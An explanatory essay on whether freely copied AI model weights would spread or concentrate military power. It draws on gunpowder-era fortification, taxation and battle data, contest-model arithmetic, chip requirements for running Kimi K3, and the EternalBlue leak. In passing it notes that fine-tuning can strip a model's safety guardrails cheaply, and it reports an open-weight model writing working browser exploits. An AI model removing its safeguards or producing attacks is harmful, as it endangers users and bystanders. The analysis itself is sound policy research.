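# Disanalogies between historical military technologies and freely copied AI models

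## How weapons that everyone could obtain came to favour large states

A trained AI model is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its output for any input. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which takes huge quantities of data and of compute, meaning chips and the work they do. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes compute too. Some developers keep a model closed, holding the weights on their own machines and selling access. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and modify. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are usually closed. Open-weight models tend to reach the same capability later, and this delay is called the lag.

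Armies, small countries, rebels and private companies can all use open-weight models, but the history of gunpowder gives a reason to doubt that a military technology anyone can copy will spread power around. Guns reached most of Europe between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries, and by the end of that time a few large states held much more of the continent than any had held at the start.

Weapons first diffused, meaning that they spread from their original holders to others. Their complements, the other things needed to make them effective, stayed expensive. These included fortresses, trained crews, ships and stores of powder. Governments that could pay for the complements then absorbed or outlasted those that could not.

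Centralization can happen between states, when military power gathers in fewer or larger states, or within a state, when a ruler or small group gains power at the expense of everyone else in the country. Either can happen without the other. A continent could end up with five large countries, each with a strong parliament, or with fifty small ones, each under a despot.

### Cannon and walls

Cannon did not stay rare for long. The English fired small ones at Crécy in 1346, and a maker at Laon in northern France was at work by 1358. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) uses a catalogue of 422 cannon makers in 129 European cities, which includes only makers whose guns or records survive.

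Medieval town walls were tall and thin because they were built to keep out soldiers and catapult stones. Many towns could afford them, often with help from a local lord. Cannon made these walls nearly useless. Fortresses that had held out for a year could now fall within hours, as Gennaioli and Voth (2015) note in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*. In 1453 the Ottomans broke through the walls of Constantinople with a giant gun made by Orban, a Hungarian cannon maker.

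By about 1525, Italian engineers had designed a fortress that could withstand cannon fire. The trace italienne had low, thick walls with earth behind or inside them to absorb the shot, and a star-shaped outline that gave the defenders' guns a clear field of fire. An attacker usually had to surround it and starve it out, which was slow and costly. But few towns could pay for such a fortress on their own. Siena built new walls in 1553 against a threat from Florence, but according to Mangini and Petroff it then had too little money left to hire soldiers to man them, and surrendered. Antwerp finished the walls it began rebuilding in 1542, but the debt weakened the city for the religious wars of the 1560s.

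Towns tried to pool their money and stay independent, but a fortress on the edge of a region also protects the towns behind it, so each interior town preferred to let the others pay. A rich interior town would also rather build its own walls than send money to a distant border. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities, defeated Denmark in the late 1300s and took territory from it, then gave the land up because no member would pay to hold it. In the Dutch Republic, Delft stopped its rival The Hague from building walls, and when Spain threatened, Delft proposed burning The Hague down so that the Spanish could not use it. A state that could tax was able to settle such quarrels by taking money from the interior and building at the frontier.

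Mangini and Petroff looked for traces of this in a map of 6,378 fortified towns, mostly in Central Europe. Before gunpowder, the strongest walls stood throughout the interior of states, whereas walls that could withstand cannon stood closer to borders. Nearness to limestone, a bulky building material, predicts where towns built walls in the earlier period but not in the later one, as one would expect if states had begun paying to haul stone where they needed it. The new walls also cluster where borders disappeared, which is how they measure the merging of small polities. In an average square of their map, about 49 km of border vanished between 1190 and 1450, and about 87 km between 1450 and 1790. The later period is longer, so the yearly rate rose by roughly a third.

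The map groups the walls built from 1450 to 1800 into a single period, so it cannot show whether the need for walls produced larger states or states grew first and then built walls. It also omits Britain, western France and nearly all of Italy.

### Armies and taxes

States had to pay for trained forces as well as walls. Firearms worked best when soldiers had drilled together, because much of the skill was tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. States therefore began to keep soldiers in garrisons all year instead of hiring them for a campaign. After 1650 they kept permanent navies as well, and in the eighteenth century even a small English warship cost more than the total capital of the largest industrial firms. Between 1550 and 1780, the number of soldiers and sailors rose from 66,000 to 188,000 in England and from 9,000 to 253,000 in Austria. Governments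 regularly spent 80% or more of their money on war.

The money came from taxes. Gennaioli and Voth estimate that the combined yearly revenue of the major European powers rose from 214 tons of silver in 1500 to 4,400 tons in 1780. Even after adjusting for silver's loss of value, revenue grew more than thirteenfold, far more than growth in incomes could explain.

Tax revenue grew very unevenly. The average tax take per head rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days of an urban worker's wages in England but slipped from 1.7 to 1.5 days in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and one twentieth of it in 1780. *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2013) compiled revenue series for twelve states and found the same spread, with revenue rising more than sixtyfold in England and more than fifteenfold in France, while Venice, Poland and the Ottomans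 fell behind. Poland's nobles could block reform because their assembly required unanimity, and neighbouring states later divided the whole country among themselves.

### A model of money and war

Gennaioli and Voth built a simple mathematical model to explain why some states raced ahead and others dropped out. Take two rulers at war. Each has L soldiers and revenue R, and the military strength of each is

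L^α × R^λ

The manpower exponent, α, sets how strongly the number of soldiers raises a side's strength, and the money exponent, λ, does the same for revenue. A side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two sides' combined strength. If the armies are equal in size, the manpower terms cancel out and only revenue matters.

Suppose one ruler has four times the revenue of the other. With λ at 0.5, the richer side's strength is 4^0.5, or 2, against 1 for the poorer side, so it wins 67% of the time. With λ at 2, its strength is 4², or 16, against 1, and it wins 94% of the time. The table adds the revenue gap between England and Poland in 1500 (2 to 1) and in 1780 (20 to 1). These two countries were not regular enemies and are included only to show scale.

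| Money exponent (λ) | Revenue 2 to 1 | Revenue 4 to 1 | Revenue 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 67% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 99.8% |

Both sides have the same λ, meaning they fight with the same kind of weapons, and the formula doesn't require either side to be short of cannon. The richer side wins because money buys the complements to those weapons.

The next question is how much revenue a ruler will choose to raise. Raising more means taking tax collection away from local lords, who resist, and the cost of overcoming them grows with the square of the revenue. Call the size of that cost c. In a world without war the ruler stops at a revenue of 1/c. A threat of war changes the sum in three ways. War consumes the revenue of the year in which the rulers fight it. The loser forfeits his later revenue to the winner, so a ruler who builds up his taxes may be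 building them up for someone else. Against these two losses stands one gain, that extra revenue improves the odds of seizing what the rival has. For two equal rivals who face a war with probability θ, the revenue each one chooses comes to

R = (1/c) × [1 + θ(λ − 3)/4]

If λ is below 3, the term in brackets is less than 1 and the threat of war makes both rulers raise less than they would in peace. With war certain and λ at 0.5, each raises only 37.5% of the peacetime amount. When money hardly affects who wins, a full treasury is mainly a prize for the enemy. That runs against the best-known account of European states, by the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that war made the state and the state made war. Gennaioli and Voth's answer is that war made states only once money had begun to win wars, which is why centuries of medieval fighting produced so few strong ones. (They prove that a stable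 outcome exists for λ up to 1. Above that, the formula holds only if an equal outcome exists at all.)

Rivals are seldom equal, and in the model unequal rivals diverge. In a simplified version of the contest, Gennaioli and Voth show that at middling values of λ, a threat of war leads a cohesive country to raise more revenue and a divided country to raise less. If the divided country is also much worse at fighting, its revenue falls outright as λ rises, because its ruler has no hope of catching up and stops trying.

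The value of λ also affects which ruler starts wars. When λ is low, the poorer ruler gains from attacking because he has a fair chance of winning a rich prize, and war tends to break up large states. When λ is high, the richer ruler attacks, and land passes from small states to large ones.

### What the battles show

To test whether money came to matter more, Gennaioli and Voth recorded how often the side with more revenue won in 374 battles fought in Europe from 1500 onwards, 80 of them at sea. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time (some battles were draws), and a bigger lead in revenue did not improve its chances. After 1650 it won more often, and its chances grew with its lead.

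The statistical evidence is weaker than that contrast suggests. Across the 257 battles in the main regressions, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of winning from 54.5% to 62.8%, while differences in population had no systematic effect. Only 38 of the battles with full data date from before 1650, against 215 afterwards. The estimated effect of money is 0.45 for the early group, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and 0.62 for the late one. Gennaioli and Voth call the late estimate highly significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest threshold in common use. With so few early battles, the data are consistent with a growing role for money but do not firmly establish it.

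In the contest formula, the later estimate corresponds to a λ of roughly 1, well below 3. But small advantages in individual battles add up over a war. A side with a 60% chance of winning each battle will win a best-of-nine series 73% of the time.

The data also leave out sieges, which is a larger gap. The English soldier Roger Boyle estimated in the 1670s that there were twenty sieges for every battle, and the new fortresses mattered mainly in sieges. The test therefore misses most of the fighting in which expensive complements should have mattered most. Money could well have had a larger effect than the battles suggest, but data on battles alone are not enough to establish this.

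The tax records fit the model somewhat better. Gennaioli and Voth estimated the military value of money in each period and compared it with tax revenue. Revenue was higher when money mattered more in battle, and the increase was about two and a half times as large in cohesive countries as in those with deep regional or ethnic divisions. After 1650, a divided country had a one in three chance of its tax revenue falling relative to wages over a given half-century, compared with one in eight for a cohesive country. These are correlations in 53 observations, and Gennaioli and Voth do not present them as proof of causation.

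The model has only two rulers, so it leaves out alliances, and a weak state cannot survive by playing two strong ones against each other. The winner in the model takes everything, whereas most real losers gave up a province or paid an indemnity. Rulers cannot borrow, although Gennaioli and Voth argue that allowing some borrowing would not overturn the results. Army sizes are also fixed, which makes the model a poor fit for the period after 1789, when conscription made the number of soldiers decisive again.

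### Fewer states, or larger ones?

The last step of the pattern, in which states that can pay absorb the rest, is the most disputed. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* gives the standard account as a fall from as many as 500 independent states in 1500 to 30 in 1900. Tilly's own estimate was a fall from about 200 to 25.

Abramson (2016), however, mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790 in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* and found that the typical state was small in 1100 and even smaller in 1790. The average area doubled after 1400, but only because a handful of states were very large. Small states were also more likely to survive than large ones, and the supposed revolution in warfare had no visible effect on their chances. Abramson argues that this was because money could buy soldiers as well as guns. Fifteenth-century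 Venice had 60% more revenue than France, and a rich city could hire an army for a season as easily as a king could.

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) used Abramson's maps in *War Did Make States* but reached a different conclusion. They agree that the number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790. But a count gives a tiny abbey the same weight as Russia, so they instead measured the probability that two points chosen at random in Europe lie in the same state. It rose from 0.09 to 0.23, which is like going from eleven equal states to a little over four. They also matched border changes to 346 wars between states. Larger states gained territory much faster in wartime than in peace. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, while the reverse was true in peacetime, when dynastic marriages and inheritance could merge whole kingdoms. States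 also grew without war, as the Habsburgs owed much of their early growth to marriage and France gained slightly more land in peace than in war.

Both findings can be true, because dozens of statelets survived between the great powers while the great powers took most of the land. For military power, the share of land that the largest states hold matters more than the number of states, so Cederman and colleagues' measure is the better guide to centralization between states. Abramson's evidence still corrects the story in one respect. The new warfare rewarded the ability to pay for it, and for a long time some very small states could. Mangini and Petroff likewise note that cities rich enough to build their own modern walls kept their independence longer.

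The concentration kept rising until the early twentieth century and then fell, reaching 0.17 after the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Cederman and colleagues suggest nationalism and norms against conquest as possible reasons. Costly weapons still existed during the decline, so expensive complements alone do not guarantee ever larger states.

### Who controlled the money

The same pressure had different results within the surviving states. Medieval kings in Western Europe could usually spend as they liked but needed a parliament's consent to raise extra taxes, and parliaments were slow to pay for wars they could not control. *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) covers 101 territories from 1500 to 1800. More than half gave the crown power over taxes, one in ten gave parliament power over spending,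 and the rest kept the old division. In any given year, a territory whose ruler had been at war throughout the previous decade was 3.6 percentage points more likely to cut its parliament's tax powers than one whose ruler had not fought at all in that decade.

War usually strengthened the ruler. *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy* (Bosshart and Weigand, 2025) traces a similar effect in towns in the path of the Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648). Rulers gained executive power during the fighting to supply troops and prevent plunder, and afterwards they used it for propaganda and repression.

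England, by contrast, became one of the most heavily taxed countries in Europe with its parliament in charge of the money. Karaman and Pamuk found that under the pressure of war, representative governments were better at raising taxes in urban, commercial economies, and authoritarian ones were better in rural economies. Cox and colleagues report that even among absolute monarchies, all but one handed control over part of their spending to towns or regional parliaments in return for war funds. A ruler who needs other people's money has to bargain with them or coerce them, and both were common in early modern Europe. Centralization between states therefore went together with despotism in some countries and parliamentary government in others.

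### From cannon to files

In the gunpowder story, the weapon was the part that everyone could get. An open-weight model is like a cannon in this respect, and it also needs complements: chips and electricity for inference, people who know how to use the output, and, for many military uses, drones or guns for the model to steer. If victory depends on buying large amounts of these, λ is high and the European pattern should repeat, even if the weights circulate freely. But a cannon could not be copied in minutes at almost no cost, and it could not teach its owner gunnery or do the work of the tax collectors who raised the money for it. Each of these differences could change a different part of the mechanism: who holds the weapon, the size of λ or α, or the bargain between a ruler and the people who supply money and men.

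## What free copying removes from the historical pattern

A cannon founder had to buy metal and fuel and pay workers for every cannon he cast. The same is true of modern weapons, which cost far more. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) quotes an estimate of around $143 million for an American F-22 stealth fighter, and the hundredth aircraft needs its own engines and skilled labour just as the first did.

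Copying a model's weights takes only storage and bandwidth. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, at two bytes per weight. A consumer disk can hold that much, and a gigabit internet connection can transfer it in about four and a half hours. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and whoever makes it avoids the large cost of training, which the developer pays once.

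A ruler with ten times the money could buy ten times the guns. When a model can be copied freely, a richer state has no such advantage in the number of copies, although it can still buy more of the chips that run them. Copying also lets a state obtain a model without knowing how to make one. In recent decades, states that could afford an advanced weapon often did not know how to make it.

### Why advanced weapons became hard to copy

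The economist Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness", by which a latecomer can catch up cheaply by borrowing the leader's research and avoiding the leader's mistakes. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argue that this was true of the weapons of 1900 but no longer is. Copying saves money only if the copier's existing industry can use a foreign design and the copier can acquire the know-how behind it. In their account, both conditions became harder to meet as weapons grew more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Any part can interfere with the others, and tolerances are so tight that three screw heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar.

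Engineers learn to handle such problems by trial and error, so much of their knowledge is tacit. It also belongs to organizations more than to individuals. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and a rival who recruited or kidnapped one of them would get only a fragment of their collective knowledge. Even the original maker can lose the knowledge. The United States produced a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s but kept few records. When the country needed more Fogbank, most of the experts had left, and relearning the process took ten years and over $90 million.

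Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, a battleship whose speed and heavy guns made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines that such ships needed. German yards still matched the design within three to five years, because the country's steel and chemical firms could apply their existing skills to naval work. By the Gillis' figures, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

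China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and had much more help. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. It obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and it spent about $22 billion on developing engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet when the J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, its intended engines were not ready, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the F-22, which had been flying operationally since 2005. The J-20 was not very cheap either, at an estimated $100 million to $120 million. (They put the saving over the F-22 at 14 to 20%, but the prices they quote imply 16 to 30%.)

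Two cases are a narrow base for a general theory, and the evidence on the J-20 ends in early 2019. It shows that imitation took China more than twenty years, but Gilli and Gilli do not claim that China could never catch up. The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was already ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that it was striking how few countries had got even that far, since the underlying physics dates from the nineteenth century.

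*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the journal that had published the Gillis' article. The Gillis had cited Michael Horowitz among the scholars who think particular technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz had also warned that closer ties between armed forces and commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". That warning matters for AI because commercial companies build most of the leading models.

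Mauro Gilli said in an interview that the most common objection to the Gillis' argument was that a state with enough political will finds a way to catch up (Gady 2019). He replied that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He was less persuasive about simpler weapons. In the same interview he said that the debate over drone warfare had almost ended, but a few years later both sides in Ukraine were using cheap drones in huge numbers. The Gillis' argument works best for weapons whose value depends on complexity, while simple ones can still spread quickly.

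### What the file contains

AI models are easy to copy even though, by this reasoning, their complexity and their makers' largely tacit know-how should make copying very hard. The weights are the finished product, whereas blueprints are only instructions for making one. The fifty terabytes that Chinese hackers took could hold 25 models with a trillion weights each, but the people who received the data still had to learn how to build an aircraft. Someone who downloads a model's weights has a working model as soon as they have chips to run it on.

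Tacit skill gets into the weights during training. For example, developers ask people to rank a model's replies and use the rankings to adjust the weights. This works even if the people can't explain why one reply is better than another. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) calls the result "tacit machine knowledge" and notes that software can carry it far beyond the laboratory where it formed. The research institute RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), describes weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they combine its investments in data, algorithms and compute.

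A fighter aircraft also embodies its makers' skill, and an air force can buy one without having that skill. But the air force cannot duplicate the aircraft, and it depends on the seller for the next delivery. Customers of closed models are in a similar position. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended two of its models for all customers after the US government restricted access by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the controls. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam et al., 2026) cites the episode as a reason for organizations to want models they control themselves. Neither a supplier nor its government can cut off a foreign army that already has the weights on its own machines.

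An army that copies a model still has to make it useful. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* argues that a model arrives without the context of the organization that receives it, so access alone does not give the organization new knowledge. The Gillis made a related point about hardware in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018). A stealth drone works as part of a network of ships, aircraft, satellites and skilled staff, so a good copy adds little if other parts are poor. Likewise, a model that can pick out targets in satellite images is of little use to an army that has no recent images or no missiles that can reach the targets.

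### Using a model and building the next one

Having a model's weights does not give people the abilities of the laboratory that trained it. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that he and others objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to be open. They expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy become "their own frontier lab". Alexander finds the present situation less frightening because people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve on it.

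Developers usually keep back what is needed to build a successor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that releases of open weights often leave out the training code and data. It lists Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as models with downloadable weights, whereas the BigScience project also released the data and code for its model BLOOM.

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build something like its much better successor, Llama 3. Training compresses the data into the weights and loses information, so nobody can work out from the weights exactly how the model was made. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to adapt it to a particular task or, for less than $200, to strip out its safety guardrails. But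 they need the original data or an equivalent to make a larger model or change its basic design.

Alexander's "not improve" is somewhat too strong. Lin and colleagues accept that an organization can improve an open-weight model through further training. But rebuilding the model with a different mix of data or a different design requires materials that the developer may not have released. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the organization may reach a "dead end". Working as a small group with public data and mostly a handful of chips, Lin and colleagues trained a model from scratch to sort search results by relevance, and it performed competitively with similar tools built on open weights. However, they say it is unrealistic to compete with an industrial laboratory across the full range of abilities.

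An outsider can also learn a little about the missing data from the weights. Morris and colleagues took a small model before and after fine-tuning and searched public text for passages that would push the earlier weights towards the later ones. They then trained the earlier model on 1,000 of these passages, labelled by the fine-tuned model. The resulting model classified news articles correctly 80% of the time, compared with 65% when they chose the passages at random and 88% when they used the real training data. The experiment covered only fine-tuning data, which is a tiny part of what goes into a large model, and the news classifier had just 355 million weights. An outsider would need to recover far more to build a frontier model.

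Know-how can also leave a laboratory with its staff. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that trade secret law does not cover employees' general skill and experience, which they can take to their next employer. This is close to the older pattern, in which knowledge of gun-making travelled with gun-makers. Know-how spreads more slowly this way than a model does by download, but it is very valuable. A separate RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, says that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An army with an old set of weights gets no benefit from later insights until somebody publishes a newer model.

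A country that relies on open weights can use the current model but depends on someone else, perhaps a rival, for the next one. Many states can use advanced models, but only a few can make them, and those few decide what to publish. Some centralization between states therefore remains even when copying is free.

### A shared model in the contest formula

Gennaioli and Voth's contest formula has no term for the quality of weapons, because both rulers fight with the same kind. A technology factor, A, can represent how much a model multiplies a side's strength, which becomes

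A × L^α × R^λ

As before, L is the number of soldiers and R is revenue. Dividing one side's strength by the other's gives the odds that side 1 wins:

(A₁/A₂) × (L₁/L₂)^α × (R₁/R₂)^λ

If both sides hold the same model, A₁ equals A₂, so their ratio is 1 and drops out of the odds, whether the model doubles each side's strength or multiplies it by a hundred. The odds then depend entirely on the complements, which are soldiers and revenue.

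Suppose the armies are equal in size, the richer side has four times the revenue, λ is 1, and a model multiplies the strength of any side that has it by four. That multiplier is illustrative.

| Who has the model | Odds in favour of the richer side | Richer side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Richer side only | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Poorer side only | 1 to 1 | 50% |
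| Both sides | 4 to 1 | 80% |

When free copying ends the richer side's monopoly on the model, the poorer side's chance rises from 6% to 20%. That is the same chance it would have if the model had never existed, and the two sides remain unequal.

Free copying can even hurt a weaker state. A small country with an excellent laboratory could use its own model to offset a larger neighbour's wealth, as in the third row of the table. If the weights get out, the neighbour gains the same advantage and its chance of winning rises from 50% back to 80%. Free copying, which weakens centralization between states when a large state holds the monopoly, therefore strengthens it when a small state does.

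The same reasoning applies within a state, where the government is the richer side and its opponents the poorer one. A government that alone had a powerful model would be harder to resist. Publishing the weights removes that advantage, but the government still has the treasury and the army. Free copying therefore leaves power less centralized than a government monopoly on the model would, but it does not give the opposition a better chance than it had before the model existed.

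Free copying removes only the part of an advantage that comes from exclusive possession of the file. The cancellation also requires the model to multiply both sides' strength by the same amount. If a model does more for whoever owns more chips, the richer side gains even though both have the same file, which has an effect like a higher λ. If it does more for whoever lacks trained people, the poorer side gains. If side 1 has a better closed model while side 2 uses open weights, A₁/A₂ stays above 1.

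### Leaked attack software as a test

Something similar has already happened with software. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a hacking tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it along with other stolen NSA tools, so anyone could copy a weapon that had taken a leading intelligence agency's skill to make.

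Many people used the leaked tools. According to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017), one of them had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the first famous attack, WannaCry, in May 2017. WannaCry spread from computer to computer using EternalBlue, encrypted the files it found and demanded payment in Bitcoin. Wikipedia's article *WannaCry ransomware attack* reports more than 300,000 infected machines and names the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea, as the suspect. The United States later indicted two North Koreans. Another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue on 27 June, according to Wikipedia's article *The Shadow Brokers*. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for it. Published estimates put the damage at over $8 billion for WannaCry and over $1 billion for NotPetya.

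Ordinary criminals and security researchers could use the tools too. In 2018 one researcher adapted several of them to work on every version of Windows since Windows 2000, and they became part of Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the leak changed the balance of power between states, but there is little sign that it did. Governments attributed the two best-known attacks to states that already had skilled hackers, and neither state gained an obvious lasting advantage over the United States. The NSA lost exclusive access to the tool but kept its capacity to look for new flaws. Downloading EternalBlue did not give people that capacity, just as downloading a model does not give them the laboratory that trained it. So far, this is what we would expect from the contest formula.

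The formula covers only who wins, but a leak can make everyone less safe without changing the ranking of states. Most of the harm fell on companies, hospitals and other bystanders. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the US government for "stockpiling" software flaws and said that governments' hacking tools had repeatedly leaked and caused widespread damage.

EternalBlue differs from an AI model in two important respects. First, it relied on a particular flaw, which Microsoft fixed on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak. The tool did not work on computers that had installed the update, though millions were still vulnerable at the end of 2018. No single update can make a general-purpose model useless, and a capable model can help its user look for new flaws, so published weights could remain dangerous for longer. Second, EternalBlue could run on an ordinary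 computer, so many more people could afford to use it than can afford the chips for a model with a trillion weights.

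## The cost of running a copied model

Running a model requires loading its weights into the fast memory of specialized chips. This memory is expensive, so a model that costs almost nothing to copy can still be costly to run.

### What Kimi K3 needs

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights by 27 July. According to the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model yet, though it trailed the best closed models. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, only 104 billion of the weights are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). Most layers contain 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through 16 of them.

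The chip maker AMD (2026) added up the contents of the published file and got 1,561 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can download in about three and a half hours. The file is small for its number of weights because Moonshot stores most of them in half a byte each instead of the more usual two bytes.

Using 16 experts at a time saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all 896 have to stay loaded. AMD spread the model over eight of its MI355X chips, and the weights plus a single million-token task filled about 71% of their memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a machine with eight Nvidia B300s and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* lists a setup with 32 of the still older H200s. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for 2% of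 the file.

Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them. Eight are enough to make the model run, but a larger group runs it more efficiently. To produce each token, the chips have to read weights out of memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), researchers at that institute, which tracks trends in AI, worked out the effect for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights. When B users each want 1,000 tokens of output, the rack needs about

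869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

to serve them all. With 100 users it produces some 109,000 tokens a second, and with 870 it produces 667,000. Nearly nine times as many users therefore get six times as much work out of the same chips. Beyond about 870 users, the speed of calculation becomes the limit and total output stops rising. (These are theoretical figures. After comparing them with 111 real test runs, Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's output by more than a third.)

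Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so 64 of them cost more than a million dollars. That is good value for an army with enough work for hundreds of users, but a small group with one job at a time pays for nearly the same machine and leaves most of it idle.

### From chips to copies

Since one loaded model can work on many tasks at once, the useful number is how many tasks it can handle in parallel. If we call each of these a copy at work, then

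copies at work = total compute ÷ compute per copy

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce in total if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second on short requests but only 500 million on long ones with 128,000 tokens of context. Long requests are typical of agents, models that carry out a job over many steps. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the minimum Epoch AI assumes a user wants, the chips could run 14 million copies at once on long requests or 570 million on short ones. That is about 300 to 12,000 copies per rack.

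Two armies can therefore hold the same file and get very different amounts of work from it. An army with one rack could run about 300 copies as agents that write software or read intercepted messages, while an army with a hundred racks could run about 30,000.

An army can also use compute to reason longer about each task. K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its users can set the effort to low, high or maximum. If each copy reasons for ten times as long, the same chips complete about a tenth as many tasks. An army with a hundred times the compute could run ten times as many tasks and reason ten times as long about each, or it could use all its compute on one hard problem.

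The contest model from the first section can show what such a gap is worth, with compute (C) in place of revenue. If both sides have the same model and equal armies, the odds in favour of side 1 are

(C₁/C₂)^λ

and λ now measures how strongly compute raises military strength. The table gives the better-equipped side's chance of winning.

| λ for compute | Ten times the compute | A hundred times the compute |
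|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% |
| 1 | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 99.99% |

At a λ of 0.1, a hundredfold lead in compute helps less than a twofold lead in revenue did at a λ of 1, but at a λ of 1 or more it almost decides the war. The battles after 1650 suggest a λ of about 1 for revenue, but revenue bought everything an army needed, whereas compute is only one of the things it needs. Nobody seems to have estimated λ for compute from real wars.

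λ is also unlikely to be a single number. Thirty thousand copies are no better than 300 at steering fifty drones, so λ falls towards zero once an army runs out of things for its models to control. It could be high for work that is entirely reading, writing and calculating, such as breaking into computers or designing weapons.

### One flaw or every flaw

Some activities have a small minimum effective scale, meaning they need very little compute to work at all. Suppose an attacker needs one flaw in an enemy's software, and each attempt by a copy of the model has a 1% chance of finding one. The chance of finding at least one flaw is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500, so an attacker who can run 10,000 attempts has almost no advantage over one who can run 500.

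This kind of attack is already cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A fix shows where the flaw is, so finding an unknown flaw would probably cost more, but a small criminal gang could afford even ten times the price.

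Cheap attacks had not visibly raised the general level of harm by autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports polls from that June and September that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents. But public polls would not detect a foreign agency secretly reading an army's files, and the September poll came before the Firefox report.

Defence needs much more compute than attack, because the defender has to check every program on every machine and check again whenever somebody changes the code. Governing territory is similar, because a state that wants to watch a whole border or assess the taxes of ten thousand villages has to do the work everywhere, and doing it very well in one village does not help with the others. Open weights therefore spread the power to disrupt more widely than the power to govern, and a group with one rack of chips could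 do serious damage to a large state without being able to govern in its place.

### When both sides have more compute

So far one side has had more compute than the other. But compute is growing quickly for nearly everyone, and this can change who has the advantage even if both sides' compute grows at the same rate. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this with simple models of war. In two of them, a land invasion and a search for software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

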